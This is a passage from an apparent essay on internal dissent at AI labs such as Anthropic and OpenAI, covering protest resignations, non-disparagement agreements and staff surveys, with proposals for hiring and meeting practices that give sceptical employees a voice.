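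This suggests that at least some people at the company can say alarming things. Hubinger wrote under his own name about his own employer, a few weeks before it was due to publish a prospectus. Few companies in any industry have a senior employee who would do that. But he is senior, and an engineer four weeks into the job can't assume she has the same freedom.

Amodei followed his statement of agreement with a plan to keep building. As paddo points out, when a chief executive agrees with the person who has just quit in protest, their disagreement is about what the facts require rather than the facts themselves. Staff at Anthropic can apparently say that the technology may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to prevent it. The remaining disagreement is whether a company in that position should continue. Coxon argued his side from outside, and later joined the protesters at the company's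 headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

When people who reject the strategy leave, the lab loses those whose objections its remaining staff are least likely to raise. Each departure also makes it a little more likely that the next doubter will be alone on the team. These losses remain even if one reads the departures as a healthy division of labour, in which people who reject the strategy criticize it freely from outside while those who accept it stay and do the work.

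### What staff tell reporters

In November 2026, Mills reported, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said the companies should stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

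This is strong evidence that people inside both labs were arguing about how to release models and also about whether to build them. It counts against the simplest version of the worry, that screening for mission leaves nobody to object. OpenAI's staff seem to have similar doubts, although far less is known about how it screens for values. This suggests that the state of the technology may influence these doubts more than the hiring interview does.

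The report can't show how common the doubts are. If all two dozen sources had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about half of 1% of its staff. It is also unclear whether the sources had told their managers what they told a journalist. People may turn to anonymous interviews when raising concerns inside the company has failed. Former employees who spoke to the Washington Post about Anthropic's culture asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation, according to Slashdot's extract. Fear of retaliation keeps people quiet even if the company would not have retaliated.

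Both companies said they were prepared to slow down. A spokesperson for OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. A delay like that may have started with an employee's objection. If so, telling staff who objected and what happened next would do more to encourage the next person with doubts to speak up than a general promise to listen.

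### OpenAI's near-unanimous letter

A lab's staff can be almost unanimous without a demanding mission screen, as OpenAI's were in November 2023. More than 700 of its about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of those directors.

The OpenAI employees who signed the letter calling for Altman's return had several reasons to do so, although from the outside it looked like overwhelming agreement. Most probably did want him back, but a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was also in danger of collapsing. Colleagues could see who had signed. After the first few hundred names, an employee who thought the board might have had a point would gain nothing by refusing to sign and would face awkward conversations, and the company might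 cease to exist within the week whether or not she signed.

Events in 2024 suggest that the agreement was weaker than it looked, at least among safety staff. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune that August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. People had left for various reasons, and some of the signatories must have sincerely changed their minds. But a lab's leaders could not have predicted those departures by counting signatures.

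In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox one reason former employees had been slow to explain themselves. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. Altman said that the terms embarrassed him and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

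In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to support a culture of open criticism.

### Why counting resignations doesn't settle it

Both sides of the argument can explain any number of protest resignations, so comparing labs by that number can't settle whether screening for mission narrows dissent. Many resignations could mean that a lab behaves badly, or that it hires people with unusually firm principles. No resignations could mean that the staff are content, that screening has removed everyone who might object, or that the objectors are staying until their shares vest.

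Suppose two labs with 2,000 employees each see ten public resignations over safety. At one, 200 people have serious doubts and one in twenty of them quits publicly, while at the other, 20 people have serious doubts and half of them do. Newspapers would report the same number of resignations for both labs, even though the first has ten times as much dissent, nearly all of it silent.

Money is one of several things that affect what share of doubters leave and say why. Coxon resigned ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, after less than a year there, so he presumably gave up unvested shares. A colleague who arrived in 2022 and could already sell would lose a much smaller fraction of her holdings by leaving. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in a company that has been public for two decades, so they have no listing to wait for.

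The labs' contracts also differ. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms would have hidden protest resignations before May 2024, so a count that starts earlier will make dissent there seem to rise abruptly. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that such clauses conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to keep some staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year. An unhappy researcher there might prefer to leave quietly and negotiate.

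Some resignations also get far more attention than others. paddo counts 169 million views for Coxon's posts, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike had run a large part of OpenAI's safety research, while Coxon was a young researcher who had been at Anthropic for less than a year. The difference has more to do with how worried the public had become by 2026, and with Anthropic's approaching share sale, than with how much each departure revealed. MPR News carried an Associated Press report on Coxon, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the day after he posted. A tester who leaves a smaller lab for the same reasons may get no press coverage.

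A better measure would compare what people think with what they say while they are still employed. A lab could have an outside firm survey its staff anonymously on whether the next model should be released and whether the company should be building it. It could then check how often anyone had raised either point in a meeting. If 15% of staff thought the company should stop and nobody had ever told a manager, the lab would know that staff were keeping their dissent to themselves. If only 1% thought so, even though many experts in the field do, the lab's hiring might be filtering out people who hold that view.

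### Keeping a screen without losing the doubters

A lab can screen for conduct without screening for most opinions. It needs people who report faults, keep secrets, tell the truth about their mistakes and accept delays. It doesn't obviously need them to agree that a careful company should be at the frontier. Someone who thinks the lab's work is unwise can still want its safety tests to work, and may want this more than colleagues who support the work.

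Interviewers could judge candidates' reasoning and ignore their conclusions. They might ask each candidate for the best argument against the lab's strategy and the best reply to it, then score both on a fixed scale. A candidate who can present only one side, whichever it is, has probably not thought much about the strategy. Structured scoring of this kind predicts job performance better than unstructured conversation, though nobody has shown that it protects dissent.

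The lab could test whether its interviewers judge a candidate's reasoning separately from the conclusion. It could write two equally well-reasoned answers, one concluding that Anthropic should exist and the other that it shouldn't, and show each to half of the interviewers in otherwise identical transcripts. If the second answer gets lower marks for reasoning, the interviewers are marking the conclusion. Rivera used invented CVs in much the same way to reveal hidden preferences at law firms and banks. The test would take an afternoon, but no lab has published one.

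A bolder step is to hire some sceptics on purpose. Assigning somebody to argue against each launch would be easier, but Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that groups with a person who really disagreed came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of assigned devil's advocate. This held even when the devil's advocate privately believed what she had been told to argue, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. The study covered only short laboratory discussions, and real dissenters who annoy their colleagues for years may become less effective.

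Hirschman described how officials in the Johnson administration who had doubts about Vietnam became recognized as the house critics. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and could safely discount the criticism because they knew in advance what it would be. A lab that hired one famous sceptic and invited her to every launch meeting would risk the same thing. Asch's result suggests hiring several sceptics and putting at least two on the same team. They could have ordinary jobs testing models, so that most of what they say concerns particular faults.

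Some sceptics won't accept a job offer. A person who thinks the lab is endangering everyone may not want to be paid by it, and those who do join may leave within the year, as Coxon did. The lab also has legitimate worries about leaks. But many people are unsure, and Carlsmith's post suggests that an unsure person can say so publicly and still take the job.

Meetings are easier to change than hiring. Before anyone speaks, each of the eight people at the launch meeting could privately write down how likely they think it is that the launch should wait. The launch lead would then read out the numbers without names and give his own opinion last. Ahlfinger and Esser's experiment suggests that speaking last matters, since groups discussed more facts when the leader wasn't pushing a solution. If the numbers are 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 60 and 70%, the people who wrote 60 and 70 learn that they aren't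 alone, and the launch lead knows to ask what they have seen.

The findings on fairness and loyalty also suggest a change to onboarding. Newcomers could spend ten minutes writing about whom they would let down if they hid a fault to protect a colleague. In the experiments, a short writing task changed how willing people were to report one another, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

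A lab that tries any of this should track the new hires who argued against its strategy at interview. It could record their names, withhold the list from their managers, and check two years later how many are still there, how often they have objected and whether their objections have changed any launch. If most have stayed but stopped objecting, the lab would need to ask them privately whether they had been persuaded.
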